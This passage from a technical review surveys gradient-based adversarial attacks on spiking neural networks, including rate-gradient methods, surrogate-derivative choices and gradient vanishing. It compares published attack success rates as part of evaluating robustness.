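
This is ordinary backpropagation in an ANN, with $\partial r/\partial I$ in place of the derivative of the activation function. At the bottom layer, the rates are the pixel values, so the result is the gradient with respect to the image.

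The attacker knows the weights but still has to find $\partial r/\partial I$, the derivative of a neuron's firing rate with respect to its average current. No exact derivative exists, because the rate also depends on when the current arrives. Bu and colleagues approximate the derivative using the static current-to-rate curve, which gives the firing rate of a neuron that receives the same current at every step.

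For an IF neuron, this curve is a ramp. The rate is zero for negative currents, rises with a slope of $1/\theta$, and stays at 1 once the current reaches the threshold $\theta$. In a real network the current fluctuates, so a neuron whose average current is above the threshold may still stay silent at some steps, and a slope of zero would be wrong for it. Bu and colleagues therefore stretch the ramp to end at $\beta\theta$, with $\beta = 2$, which lowers its slope to $1/(\beta\theta)$.

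The curve for a LIF neuron is more awkward. Starting from zero, a constant current $I$ brings the potential after $t$ steps to

$$u[t] = I\,\frac{1-\tau^t}{1-\tau}.$$

Setting this equal to $\theta$ and solving for $t$ gives the time to the first spike. The neuron can fire only at whole time steps, so the result is rounded up, and the firing rate is its inverse:

$$r = \left\lceil \log_\tau \frac{I - (1-\tau)\theta}{I} \right\rceil^{-1}$$

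If the current is at or below $(1-\tau)\theta$, the potential never reaches the threshold and the firing rate is zero. When the leak $\tau$ and the threshold $\theta$ are both 0.3, as in the earlier example, this limit is 0.21.

A neuron with a leak of 0.5 and a threshold of 1 fires only if the input current is above 0.5. At a current of 0.6, its potential rises to 0.6, 0.9 and then 1.05, so it fires every third step. It fires every second step at currents from 2/3 up to just below 1, and at every step when the current is 1 or more. The curve of firing rate against current is therefore a staircase, with zero slope on each stair and a jump between stairs. The stairs become narrower towards 0.5. Smoothing the curve by not rounding the time between spikes to whole steps does not help enough, because the slope then goes to infinity as the current falls towards 0.5.

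Bu and colleagues replace the staircase with two straight lines:

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial I} \approx \begin{cases} \gamma & 0 \le I \le (1-\tau)\theta \\[4pt] \dfrac{1-\gamma(1-\tau)\theta}{(\beta+\tau-1)\,\theta} & (1-\tau)\theta < I \le \beta\theta \\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The parameter $\gamma$, set to 0.2, gives neurons that would stay silent under a constant current a small slope instead of a slope of zero. In the example, the slope is 0.2 up to a current of 0.5 and 0.6 from there to 2. Without a leak, the formula reduces to the stretched ramp.

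The adversary runs the real SNN forward, records each neuron's average current, backpropagates once through the layers using these slopes, and passes the resulting gradient to FGSM or PGD.

### Results against STBP

The table gives attack success rates, in percent, from Bu and colleagues. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for CIFAR10-DVS, and PGD took five steps. For the transferred attacks, the attacker computed the gradient on a similar network trained from a different random start, then tried the altered input on the victim network.

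| Victim | Attack | STBP | RGA | STBP, transferred | RGA, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11-layer network, no leak | FGSM | 86.28 | 93.74 | 68.03 | 73.26 |
| 11-layer network, no leak | PGD | 99.49 | 99.83 | 86.46 | 87.13 |
| 11-layer network, leak 0.5 | PGD | 99.83 | 99.77 | 93.68 | 93.04 |
| 17-layer network, leak 0.9 | FGSM | 84.24 | 92.93 | 67.11 | 80.11 |
| 11-layer network, Poisson encoding | PGD | 51.90 | 57.14 | 37.09 | 41.19 |
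| CIFAR10-DVS, leak 0.9 | FGSM | 59.51 | 59.56 | 48.50 | 47.93 |

RGA has its clearest advantage in single-step attacks on images. White-box PGD with direct encoding succeeds almost every time with either gradient, so it is a poor test of which is better. The two gradients perform equally well on event data.

An attacker facing Poisson encoding can estimate the firing rates better by running the network for more time steps than the victim does. Doubling the time steps from 16 to 32 for the attack only raised RGA's single-step success rate from 58.03% to 60.53%. STBP's rose slightly less, from 54.98% to 56.81%.

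The stronger attack also changed a conclusion about robustness. Sharmin and colleagues had found in 2020 that leaky neurons made a small SNN harder to attack. Bu and colleagues trained six larger SNNs with leak factors from 0.5 to 1, along with an ANN of the same design with quantized activations. The SNNs were about as vulnerable as the ANN under single-step STBP attacks, but all six were more vulnerable than the ANN under RGA.

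RGA also saves time, but the saving is modest when the network runs for only a few time steps. In *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, PGD on an 18-layer network with four time steps took 1.58 seconds per image with RGA and 2.15 with STBP.

### Backward Pass Through Rate

A year before RGA, *SNN-RAT* (Ding, Bu and colleagues, 2022) described a simpler rate gradient called Backward Pass Through Rate (BPTR). The forward pass uses the real spiking neurons. In the backward pass, a straight-through estimator replaces each neuron's behavior over $T$ steps with a constant slope of $1/T$, so BPTR needs no current-to-rate curve or shape parameters. This relies on the nearly linear relation between the firing rates of adjacent layers when neurons have no leak.

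Ding and colleagues compared BPTR with backpropagation through time (the STBP gradient) and with the older method of copying the weights into an ANN. They attacked undefended networks with eight time steps. The table gives the networks' accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Victim | Attack | Copied weights | BPTR | Through time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 11 layers | FGSM | 54.34 | 10.59 | 12.78 |
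| CIFAR-10, 11 layers | PGD | 37.30 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 16 layers | FGSM | 63.32 | 16.46 | 14.13 |
| CIFAR-100, 11 layers | FGSM | 41.80 | 6.10 | 5.30 |

The copied-weights attack and BPTR both ignore timing in the backward pass, but BPTR keeps the spiking forward pass and is far more effective. On these networks, it is almost as effective as an attack using the full gradient through time, which took nearly three times as long to compute.

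The difference is much larger on networks that Ding and colleagues had trained to resist attacks. Their defended 11-layer network kept 34.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with BPTR, but only 21.16% under PGD with the gradient through time. Testing this defence with the rate gradient alone would have overestimated the network's accuracy under attack by almost 14 points.

### Putting some of the timing back

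Hao, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *Threaten Spiking Neural Networks through Combining Rate and Temporal Information*, begin with an example of what a rate gradient misses. An IF neuron with a threshold of 1 receives an input of +1.5 at three time steps and −0.5 at three others. Each spike subtracts 1 from its potential. The average current is 0.5 whatever the order, but the number of spikes varies:

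| Order of the inputs | Steps with a spike | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|
| alternating, positive first | 1, 3, 5 | 3/6 |
| all positive inputs first | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4/6 |
| all negative inputs first | 5, 6 | 2/6 |

For neurons that start at zero and reset by subtraction, with a threshold of 1, they derive the exact relation

$$r = I - \frac{1}{T}\Bigl(v[T] + (1-\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} v[t]\Bigr),$$

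where $v[t]$ is the potential left after any reset at step $t$. Hao and colleagues treat the term in brackets as the timing information that an SNN retains. Without a leak, only the final potential remains in it, and dividing by $T$ makes that small in a long run. With a leak, the sum grows with $T$ and the term need not disappear.

If this is right, a pure rate gradient should do worse on networks with more leak. Hao and colleagues saw this pattern with a gradient they built from the average ratio of rate to current. In single-step attacks on CIFAR-10, it beat STBP on a network without a leak (92.56% against 86.28%) but lost on a network with a leak factor of 0.5 (88.34% against 91.71%). Under PGD on CIFAR10-DVS, it trailed STBP by 3 percentage points without a leak and by 13 with one.

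Their attack, the hybrid adversarial attack based on rate and temporal information (HART), keeps the forward pass of STBP and changes the backward pass in two ways. It cuts the leak and reset paths between time steps, and it averages the remaining gradient over time before passing it to the layer below:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j^{l-1}} = \sum_i w_{i,j}^{l-1}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i^{l}}\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g\bigl(u_i^{l}[t]\bigr)$$

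The gradient is now the same at every time step, as in RGA, but the slope for each neuron comes from applying the surrogate $g$ to its actual potentials rather than from its average current. The attacker can add up the values of $g$ during the forward pass, and the backward pass then visits each layer only once.

The surrogate is a triangle centred on the threshold, and its width controls how much the attack uses spike timing. A wide triangle covers most potentials, so neurons with different spike orders get similar slopes and HART behaves like a rate attack. A narrow triangle gives a nonzero slope only at the time steps when the potential was close to the threshold. Hao and colleagues chose the width separately for different networks by trying several values, and narrower triangles worked better on leakier networks.

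The following success rates are for 11-layer networks on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Leak factor | Attack and budget | STBP | RGA | HART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | FGSM, 8/255 | 89.91 | 94.41 | 97.24 |
| 0.9 | FGSM, 8/255, transferred | 73.45 | 77.28 | 85.82 |
| 0.5 | PGD, 2/255 | 66.32 | 62.08 | 78.33 |
| 1.0 | PGD, 2/255 | 65.58 | 61.44 | 65.26 |
| 0.9, trained on adversarial examples | PGD, 8/255 | 78.55 | 74.42 | 83.54 |

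RGA succeeds less often than STBP at the small budget, which suggests that its broad slopes are a better guide to large changes than to small ones. HART does well at both budgets, but some of its advantage comes from tuning. When Hao and colleagues also tuned the width of STBP's surrogate, its single-step success on the leak-free network rose from 86.28% to 90.40%, still below HART's 96.22%. This gain removes more than half of RGA's lead over STBP on this network, so much of that lead may have come from the shape of the slopes rather than the use of rates.

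On event data, Hao and colleagues tried both HART alone and an equal mixture of the HART and STBP gradients, and reported the better of the two results. Those results therefore do not show that a gradient averaged over time is enough for event data. An attacker cannot use such a gradient to choose which time step to change, so it does not help attacks that only move spikes, such as the one in *Time Is All It Takes*.

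### Neurons and networks that break the method

RGA's current-to-rate curve assumes a neuron with a leak, a fixed threshold and a reset. The parallel spiking neuron, a newer design that computes all its time steps at once, has none of these. Its potential at each step is a learned weighted sum of the inputs at all steps, including later ones, and it learns a separate threshold for each step. If the weights for one step have a negative sum, a stronger constant current makes the neuron less likely to fire at that step, whereas RGA's curve never falls as the current rises.

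Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, could not apply RGA or BPTR to these neurons. They could apply HART, but it did much worse than STBP. On a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, HART succeeded on 44.71% of images after 100 steps of a PGD variant with automatic step sizes, compared with 78.49% for STBP. Wang and colleagues attribute HART's poor result to its derivation from one particular kind of neuron. But HART also did worse than STBP on IF neurons, which its derivation covers, with a success rate of 64.14% compared with 75.38%.

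RGA's most striking failure is on ImageNet. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* includes attacks on a spiking transformer, a network that uses attention to combine information from different parts of an image. It classified 84.28% of images correctly and used ordinary LIF neurons, direct encoding and four time steps. With a budget of 8/255, the attacks had these success rates, in percent:

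| Attack | STBP | RGA | HART | Surrogate fitted to the victim's potentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.29 | 4.97 | 76.61 | 79.71 |
| PGD | 99.89 | 2.84 | 99.98 | 100.00 |

RGA did even worse with PGD than with a single step. Repeated steps normally help when the gradient points in a useful direction, so RGA's gradient probably carried almost no information about this network.

The cause is unknown, but the way RGA sets its slopes is a more likely explanation than averaging over time. RGA gives a slope of zero to any neuron whose average current is negative, even if the neuron fires during brief bursts of positive input. If a deep network has many such neurons, little of the gradient may reach the image. Averaging is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since HART also averages over time and succeeded on nearly every image.

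## How the step firing function makes input gradients vanish

RGA failed on ImageNet, possibly because it assigns some neurons a slope of zero. STBP has a similar weakness, because many surrogates give a slope of zero to any neuron whose potential is far from the threshold. If enough neurons have zero slope at once, the entire input gradient is zero, and the attacker can't use it to tell which parts of the input to change. Liang and colleagues found all-zero gradients for between 6% and 94% of inputs, depending on the dataset and the training loss.

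### A slope of zero

The derivative of the firing function $H(u-\theta)$ is the limit of

$$\frac{H(u+h-\theta)-H(u-\theta)}{h}$$

as $h$ shrinks to zero. If $u$ differs from $\theta$, then any $h$ smaller than the distance between them leaves the output unchanged. The numerator is 0, and so is the derivative. If $u$ equals $\theta$ exactly, lowering the potential by any amount changes the output by 1. The ratio then grows without limit as $h$ shrinks, so there is no finite derivative.

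*RMP-Loss* (2023), a paper on training SNNs, attributes vanishing or exploding gradients to the step function's derivative. In practice, a computed potential almost never equals the threshold, so an exact backward pass multiplies by zero at every spiking neuron and no gradient reaches the input.

For event data, Liang and colleagues use a rectangular surrogate that passes gradients only when the potential is between 0.05 and 0.55, a window of width 0.5 centered on the threshold of 0.3. The next table applies this window to a neuron that has a leak of 0.3 and receives the same weighted input at every step.

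| Weighted input per step | Potential | Spikes | Does the surrogate pass a gradient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | falls towards −0.71 | none | no |
| 0.02 | rises towards 0.029 | none | no |
| 0.20 | rises towards 0.286 | none | yes |
| 0.25 | alternates between 0.25 and 0.325 | every second step | yes |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | every step | no |

A neuron can thus fall outside the window because its input is too weak or too strong. Even a neuron at rest, with a potential of 0, is outside this window. For images, however, Liang and colleagues used a width of 1, which gives a window from −0.2 to 0.8 that includes the resting potential.

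Wang and colleagues measure how far a neuron has gone towards a zero gradient with what they call the gradient-vanishing degree. For a surrogate $g$ with a total area of 1 and a potential at distance $x$ from the threshold, it is

$$G(x) = \int_{-x}^{x} g(v)\,dv,$$

the share of the surrogate's area that lies closer to the threshold than the neuron does. With a rectangle of width 0.5, $G$ is 0.4 at a distance of 0.1 and reaches its maximum of 1 at a distance of 0.25. With the true derivative, $G$ is 1 at every distance above zero. Surrogates with long tails, such as the arctangent, never quite reach 1, but a far-reaching slope has problems of its own.

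### From single neurons to the whole gradient

A neuron outside the window at one time step can still pass on a gradient from later steps, because STBP adds the gradient through the leaking potential to the gradient through the spike. But if the potential is outside the window at every step, the neuron passes no gradient to the layer below. At the last step, the gradient is zero because the surrogate slope is zero and there is no later step. Both contributions are therefore zero at the step before, and so on back to step 1.

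If every neuron in even one layer is in this state, the input gradient is exactly zero. It can also be zero when each layer has a few neurons inside the window, if those neurons don't form a connected path from the output to the input. This is more likely in convolutional layers, where each neuron connects to only a small patch of the layer below.

The output layer is the narrowest point. The event-data network of Liang and colleagues has 512 neurons in its second-to-last layer but ten in its output layer. If each neuron independently had a 15% chance of being inside the window at a given step, all ten output neurons would be outside it about 20% of the time. For the 512 neurons below them, the chance would be practically zero. Real neurons are not independent, but a layer of ten can still block the gradient to every layer below it.

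A figure of 15% is realistic for some deep networks. *DS-ATGO* (2025), which proposes a training method with adaptive thresholds and surrogates, measured the share of neurons whose potentials fell inside a fixed window in a 19-layer network trained on CIFAR-100. The average was below 15.13% in the last three layers. With the paper's own method, 36.54% of neurons in the deeper layers stayed inside the window. *Adaptive Gradient Learning for Spiking Neural Networks by Exploiting Membrane Potential Dynamics* (2025) also found that many neurons left a fixed window as potentials shifted during training. Both papers focused on improving training, so neither counted input gradients that were entirely zero.

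Whether a window is narrow depends on how widely the potentials spread. If they are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 19% of them fall in the window from 0.05 to 0.55. With a standard deviation of 5, about 4% do. *Stabilizing Direct Training of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) calls the loss of gradients under a relatively narrow window "gradient starvation". It uses "gradient flood" for cases where gradients flow even far from the threshold.

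A defence can also deliberately keep neurons out of the window around the firing threshold. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes one that reduces the number of neurons near the threshold by 40%. This could make a network harder to fool, because those neurons are the easiest to flip, but it also leaves an attacker with less gradient.

### Similar problems with different causes

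Gradients can shrink with depth even when no neuron blocks them completely. *Training Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2020) derives how the gradient's variance changes from one layer to the next. This change depends on the average squared slope of the surrogate, so the gradient can vanish or explode over many layers. The surrogate's height and width and the initial weights all affect how the gradient changes.

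Shrinking matters a lot in training, where the size of the gradient sets the size of the weight update. It matters much less to an attacker using FGSM or PGD, because these attacks use only the gradient's sign. A gradient of $10^{-20}$ therefore changes the input as much as a gradient of 1, while an all-zero gradient leaves it unchanged. Rounding can turn a tiny gradient into zero, but with standard 32-bit numbers this happens only around $10^{-45}$. The networks of Liang and colleagues have seven or eight layers with weights, and each layer would have to shrink the gradient by a factor of several hundred thousand to reach that size.

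A saturated loss can also remove the gradient before it enters the network. An ANN trained with cross-entropy uses a softmax to turn its output scores into probabilities. If the correct class has probability $p$, the loss gradient with respect to its score is $p-1$, which approaches zero as $p$ approaches 1.

This can't happen in the cross-entropy networks of Liang and colleagues. Their softmax receives firing rates, which lie between 0 and 1. Even if the correct one of ten output neurons fires at every step and the others never fire, the softmax gives the correct class a probability of only

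$$\frac{e^1}{e^1+9e^0} \approx 0.23.$$

The gradient for the correct class's firing rate therefore always has a size of at least 0.77. If the input gradient of such a network is all zeros, the firing functions must be the cause.

With squared error, by contrast, the loss and its gradient are both zero when the correct neuron fires at every step and the others stay silent, because the firing rates then match the label exactly. In that case, an untargeted attack has no gradient to follow, even if every neuron is inside the window. In a targeted attack, the label is a different class, so the loss is large and its gradient is not zero.

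An attacker can avoid a saturated loss by choosing a different one. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* uses the gap between the correct class's output and the highest other output as the loss. The gradient of this gap stays at 1 for the correct class's output and −1 for the highest other output until the attack succeeds. In a test on 100 CIFAR10-DVS recordings, this loss raised the attack success rate from 69% to 72%, which the paper attributes to less gradient vanishing. Changing the loss does not help if all the output neurons are outside the window.

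A non-zero gradient may also point in the wrong direction. The same work calls this gradient mismatch and associates it with surrogates that are too flat. A flat surrogate gives a non-zero slope to neurons that no permitted input change could make fire, and their contributions can outweigh those of neurons near the threshold. The attack still changes the input, but the loss does not rise as predicted. An attacker can see immediately that a gradient is all zeros, but has to run the network on the changed input to detect mismatch.

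A gradient with many zeros is still usable. In Liang and colleagues' work on N-MNIST digits, the input gradient had up to about 1,000 non-zero entries out of 34,680. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* examined undefended networks that resisted attacks surprisingly well. Their gradients were well defined but sparse, with zeros making up 29% of the surrogate gradients in the neurons and 38% of those in the pooling layers. According to the paper, such sparsity hinders attacks, but it does not stop them.

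### How often the gradient was all zeros

Liang and colleagues ran the first iteration of an untargeted attack on 500 inputs from each of four datasets and counted the inputs whose gradient was zero in every entry.

| Dataset | Surrogate window | Accuracy, squared error | All-zero gradients, squared error | Accuracy, cross-entropy | All-zero gradients, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 0.05 to 0.55 | 99.49% | 130 (26%) | 99.42% | 256 (51%) |
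| CIFAR10-DVS | 0.05 to 0.55 | 64.60% | 41 (8%) | 64.50% | 32 (6%) |
| MNIST | −0.2 to 0.8 | 99.27% | 436 (87%) | 99.52% | 471 (94%) |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.2 to 0.8 | 76.37% | 103 (21%) | 77.27% | 105 (21%) |

A narrow window does not explain the differences between datasets, because MNIST has the wider window and by far the most all-zero gradients. Within each pair of datasets that share a window and a network design, the more accurate network has more all-zero gradients. A network with an easy task may push its output potentials far from the threshold on most inputs, while one that is often wrong probably leaves more of its potentials near the threshold. Four datasets are too few to establish this.

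Some inputs in the squared-error counts may have had no gradient because their loss was already zero. This cannot happen with cross-entropy, so the 471 MNIST images are the clearest evidence that the firing functions alone can remove the whole gradient.

An all-zero gradient is more likely to persist for event data than for images. Liang and colleagues feed images to the network as random spikes and draw new ones at each iteration, so the next draw may put some neurons back inside the window. An event recording changes only when the attacker updates it, so a zero gradient leaves the input unchanged and every later iteration produces the same zero gradient.

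The counts come from one surrogate and two network designs and do not carry over to every SNN. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2025), in *Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks*, did not see such extreme vanishing with a different training framework. Wang and colleagues still regard vanishing gradients as a main reason tests of SNN robustness are unreliable.

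Widening the window lets more gradients through, but Liang and colleagues argue that this cannot fully solve the problem, because a wide rectangle approximates the true derivative poorly. They kept the widths in the table and added a separate procedure for inputs with an all-zero gradient.

### Flipping inputs at random

The procedure is called the restricted spike flipper. It has one parameter, $\gamma$, which is the probability of flipping each input entry. When the gradient is zero in every entry, the attacker does the following:

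1. Draw a random mask with the same shape as the input, in which each entry is 1 with probability $\gamma$ and 0 otherwise.
2. Flip the input wherever the mask is 1, so that a 0 becomes a 1 and a 1 becomes a 0.
3. Check whether the perturbation is still within the budget and whether the prediction has changed.
4. If the attack has not yet succeeded and budget remains, compute the gradient again. Follow it if it is non-zero, and draw another mask if it is not.

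Liang and colleagues recommend a $\gamma$ of 0.05, which flips about 1,734 of the 34,680 entries in an N-MNIST digit in one round. Most entries in an event recording are 0, so most flips add spikes where the sensor recorded none.

For images, the attacker flips the random spikes drawn from the picture and then averages the flips over time to get a change for each pixel. With 15 time steps, a single flip changes a pixel by 1/15, or 17 brightness levels out of 255. A pixel of value $x$ produces a 1 with probability $x$, and flipping a 1 darkens the pixel while flipping a 0 brightens it. The average change is therefore

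$$\gamma\,\bigl[(1-x) - x\bigr] = \gamma\,(1-2x).$$

When $\gamma$ is 0.05, on average a black pixel rises to 0.05 and a white one falls to 0.95, so the flipper adds noise to an MNIST digit and lowers its contrast by about a tenth.

A large $\gamma$ usually restores a non-zero gradient in a single round, but the perturbation is large and the attack may not converge afterwards. With a small $\gamma$, the input may remain where the gradient is zero, so the attacker needs more rounds, and the attack is limited to 25 iterations. Untargeted attacks already succeeded almost every time with a $\gamma$ of 0.01, which flips about 347 entries of an N-MNIST digit per round. The success rate of targeted attacks peaked at a $\gamma$ of 0.05.

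The flipper works like a random restart, moving the attack to a nearby point where the gradient may be non-zero. It does not recover the missing gradient. Its mask does not depend on the weights, the loss or the label, so an attacker who wants a 3 to become an 8 draws from the same distribution as one who wants it to become a 1. Any given flip is as likely to fall on a harmful entry as on a useful one. Unlike PGD's random starts, the flipper acts only when the attack is stuck, and its flips use up part of the budget.

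When gradients were converted to spike flips by random sampling and the flipper was not used, almost all attacks succeeded unless the gradient vanished. Most of the remaining problem was therefore escaping the zero-gradient region. Random noise alone can also change a prediction, so a comparison with random flips of the same size would show how much the later gradient steps contribute.

A later test suggests that the flips can make up most of the perturbation. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* ran the attack of Liang and colleagues on N-MNIST recordings with ten time steps and 23,120 entries each. The attack succeeded on 91% of inputs, with a median of 1,162 changed entries. One round of the flipper at the recommended $\gamma$ of 0.05 would change about 1,156 entries, so if the test used that setting, a typical success needed one random round and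 hardly any other changes. The strongest attack in the same comparison changed a median of only 171 entries.

On CIFAR10-DVS, by contrast, most attacks must have succeeded without the flipper, because one round of it would change about 16,384 entries and the median attack changed only 2,191. Liang and colleagues also found few all-zero gradients on that dataset, which is consistent with this.

### The trap under cross-entropy training

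The flipper often failed on networks trained with cross-entropy. The table gives the success rates, in percent, that Liang and colleagues obtained with the flipper.

| Dataset | Targeted, squared error | Targeted, cross-entropy | Untargeted, squared error | Untargeted, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 99.44 | 16.78 | 97.38 | 90.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.72 | 40.51 | 98.68 | 98.48 |
| MNIST | 55.33 | 47.81 | 91.31 | 93.16 |
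| CIFAR10-DVS | 86.35 | 82.95 | 100 | 100 |

On N-MNIST, the success rate of targeted attacks fell from 99.44% under squared error to 16.78% under cross-entropy. Liang and colleagues describe a "trap" region in the cross-entropy networks, where the output neurons' response stays the same no matter how the flipper modifies the input.

All-zero gradients at the start of the attack do not explain the trap. On CIFAR-10, their number was almost the same for the two training losses (103 and 105), but the targeted success rate was 99.72% for the first and 40.51% for the second, cross-entropy. Many attacks on the cross-entropy network must therefore have started with a usable gradient and failed later.

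To find out why, Liang and colleagues counted the spikes in the second-to-last layer during untargeted attacks on 500 N-MNIST inputs. Over the course of the attack, the average number of spikes fell gradually in the squared-error network, but rose and then stayed constant in the cross-entropy network. They offer "one possible hypothesis" that more spikes in this layer may push the decision boundaries further apart and leave a region between them where the gradient is zero.

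The difference between the two loss functions suggests a more specific mechanism. Under squared error, the gradient for the output neurons' firing rates is zero once those rates match the label, so the neurons' potentials can stay close to the threshold. Under cross-entropy, the gradient for the correct class's rate never falls below 0.77 in size, so training can keep changing the output potentials until they leave the surrogate's window.

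This would also explain why targeted attacks are affected most. In a squared-error network, a new target label makes the loss non-zero again, and the gradient can pass through output neurons that are still inside the window. In a cross-entropy network, a new label does not restore the gradient if the output neurons are outside the window. The MNIST results do not fit this explanation well, since targeted attacks did poorly there under both losses. Recording the output potentials during an attack would test the explanation directly.

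### Raising the threshold while crafting the attack

If too many spikes in the second-to-last layer cause the trap, removing some of them should help. Liang and colleagues raised that layer's firing threshold in the forward pass while computing the adversarial example, then ran the example on the original network.

Suppose an output neuron receives 40 spikes in one time step, each with a weight of 0.02. Its potential is 0.8, which is outside the event-data window. If a higher threshold silences half the neurons that sent those spikes, the potential drops to 0.4 and the gradient can pass.

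With a higher threshold, untargeted attacks succeeded almost every time on all four datasets. Targeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 rose to about 100% success and stayed there as the threshold increased. On the event datasets, targeted success rose at first and then fell. Liang and colleagues suggest that event data produce few spikes, so a very high threshold leaves the output layer with almost no input and the loss stops changing. The best threshold depends on the data, so the attacker has to search for it. The higher threshold hardly increased the perturbation in most cases, but with a strict budget of 0.08, the targeted success rate on N-MNIST dropped.

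This experiment is better evidence for the hypothesis than the spike counts, which show only a correlation between more spikes and failed attacks. Liang and colleagues changed the number of spikes by raising the threshold, and the attacks improved. But a higher threshold also changes which neurons in the layer fire and what the output neurons receive, so the result supports the idea that the spikes play a role but doesn't show that they move the decision boundaries apart.

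The examples crafted with a raised threshold also fooled the original network. The earlier targeted success rate on CIFAR-10, 40.51%, was therefore low mostly because the gradient had vanished, and ending the evaluation there would have overstated the network's robustness.

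## Choosing a surrogate derivative for the attack

Random flips and raised thresholds help once the gradient has vanished, but a better surrogate derivative can keep it from vanishing. The attacker can choose the surrogate freely because it affects only the backward pass.

### Too narrow or too wide

Most surrogates have a total area of 1, so narrower ones are taller. Integrating such a surrogate gives a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and stands in for the step function. Widening the surrogate lets more neurons pass a gradient, but it also moves this curve further from the real step, which risks gradient mismatch.

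Suppose that brightening one pixel by the full budget raises the potentials of eleven neurons by 0.1 each. One neuron is 0.05 below the threshold, and a spike from it would add 1 to the loss. The other ten are 1 below the threshold, and a spike from any of them would lower the loss by 0.2. Brightening the pixel makes only the nearest neuron fire, so the loss rises by 1. The attacker's gradient depends on the width of the rectangle:

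| Rectangle passes gradients within | Slope inside | Gradient for a rise in all eleven potentials | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 of the threshold | 12.5 | 0 | leaves the pixel alone |
| 0.5 of the threshold | 1 | 1 | brightens it, correctly |
| 2 of the threshold | 0.25 | 0.25 × (1 − 10 × 0.2) = −0.25 | darkens it, wrongly |

In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of width on a real network. They removed 90% of the weights of a 16-layer ANN, converted it to an SNN and fine-tuned the SNN on adversarial examples. The SNN classified 89.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The table gives its accuracy after one FGSM step with a budget of 8/255, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

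| Distance from the threshold at which the surrogate reaches zero | Triangle | Rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | not tested | 87.82 |
| 0.25 | 84.04 | 70.84 |
| 0.5 | 54.87 | 57.32 |
| 1 | 54.81 | 70.93 |
| 2 | 68.01 | 83.28 |
| 3 | 75.65 | not tested |

Both shapes work best at a medium width. The attack removed less than 2 percentage points of accuracy with the narrowest rectangle and about 6 with the widest.

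The strongest single surrogate was an exponential with a height of 0.3, which reduced accuracy to 50.40%. Raising its height to 1 without changing its decay rate weakened the attack, leaving accuracy at 53.44%. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so scaling the whole gradient would not change the attack. The height probably matters because of the reset path in STBP. The gradient through the reset includes the surrogate slope, but the gradient through the leaking potential does not, so a taller surrogate gives the reset more weight.

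Schmolli and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if any of 19 gradient approximations fooled the network. Accuracy then fell to 41.1%, more than 9 points below the result for the best single surrogate. The most effective surrogate therefore varies from image to image, and no fixed width is best for all of them.

### When the training surrogate is unknown

In *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, Lun, Feng and colleagues consider an attacker who has obtained a neuromorphic device and knows the network's architecture and weights. The attacker does not know which surrogate derivative was used in training, since the device does not need to store it.

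To find out how much this matters, Lun and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 six times, using a different surrogate each time. They then attacked each network with every surrogate, using one FGSM step and a budget of 8/255. The networks had a threshold of 1, a leak of 0.5 and four time steps. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The number after each rectangle is how far it extends on either side of the threshold. The last surrogate, the potential-dependent surrogate gradient (PDSG), is Lun and colleagues' own.

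| Training surrogate | Rectangle, 0.5 | Rectangle, 1 | Rectangle, 2 | Arctangent | Triangle | PDSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, 0.5 | 29.25 | 44.50 | 50.73 | 65.35 | 38.41 | 79.85 |
| Rectangle, 1 | 27.20 | 52.36 | 64.13 | 68.56 | 41.29 | 79.56 |
| Rectangle, 2 | 20.99 | 48.33 | 73.03 | 59.41 | 37.06 | 84.68 |
| Arctangent | 25.72 | 47.10 | 60.98 | 66.91 | 37.79 | 82.07 |
| Triangle | 26.34 | 44.90 | 55.69 | 68.09 | 36.31 | 79.77 |
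| PDSG | 26.76 | 60.57 | 65.99 | 64.73 | 51.44 | 82.02 |

An attack's success depends far more on the surrogate used in the attack than on the one used in training. Attacks using the narrow rectangle succeed on 21% to 29% of images and those using PDSG on 80% to 85%, whichever surrogate the network was trained with. Keeping the training surrogate secret therefore offers little protection.

Knowing which surrogate a network was trained with may not help the attacker much. Of the six surrogates, the narrow rectangle is the weakest for attacking the network trained with it, and the triangle is the second weakest for attacking its own network. Yet these two networks classify 94.58% and 95.01% of ordinary images correctly, so both surrogates are good enough for training. Training adds up gradients from many images and can correct a poor step later, whereas FGSM takes a single step on a single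 image.

The differences shrink when the attacker can take more steps. Against the network trained with the rectangle of 1, PGD with the same budget succeeded on 99.81% of images using the training surrogate and 100% using PDSG.

### Fitting the surrogate to the potentials

Training methods had already adapted the surrogate derivative to the network's membrane potentials. For example, *Adaptive Gradient Learning for Spiking Neural Networks by Exploiting Membrane Potential Dynamics* adjusts the surrogate to the distribution of potentials at each time step. PDSG applies the same idea to attacks.

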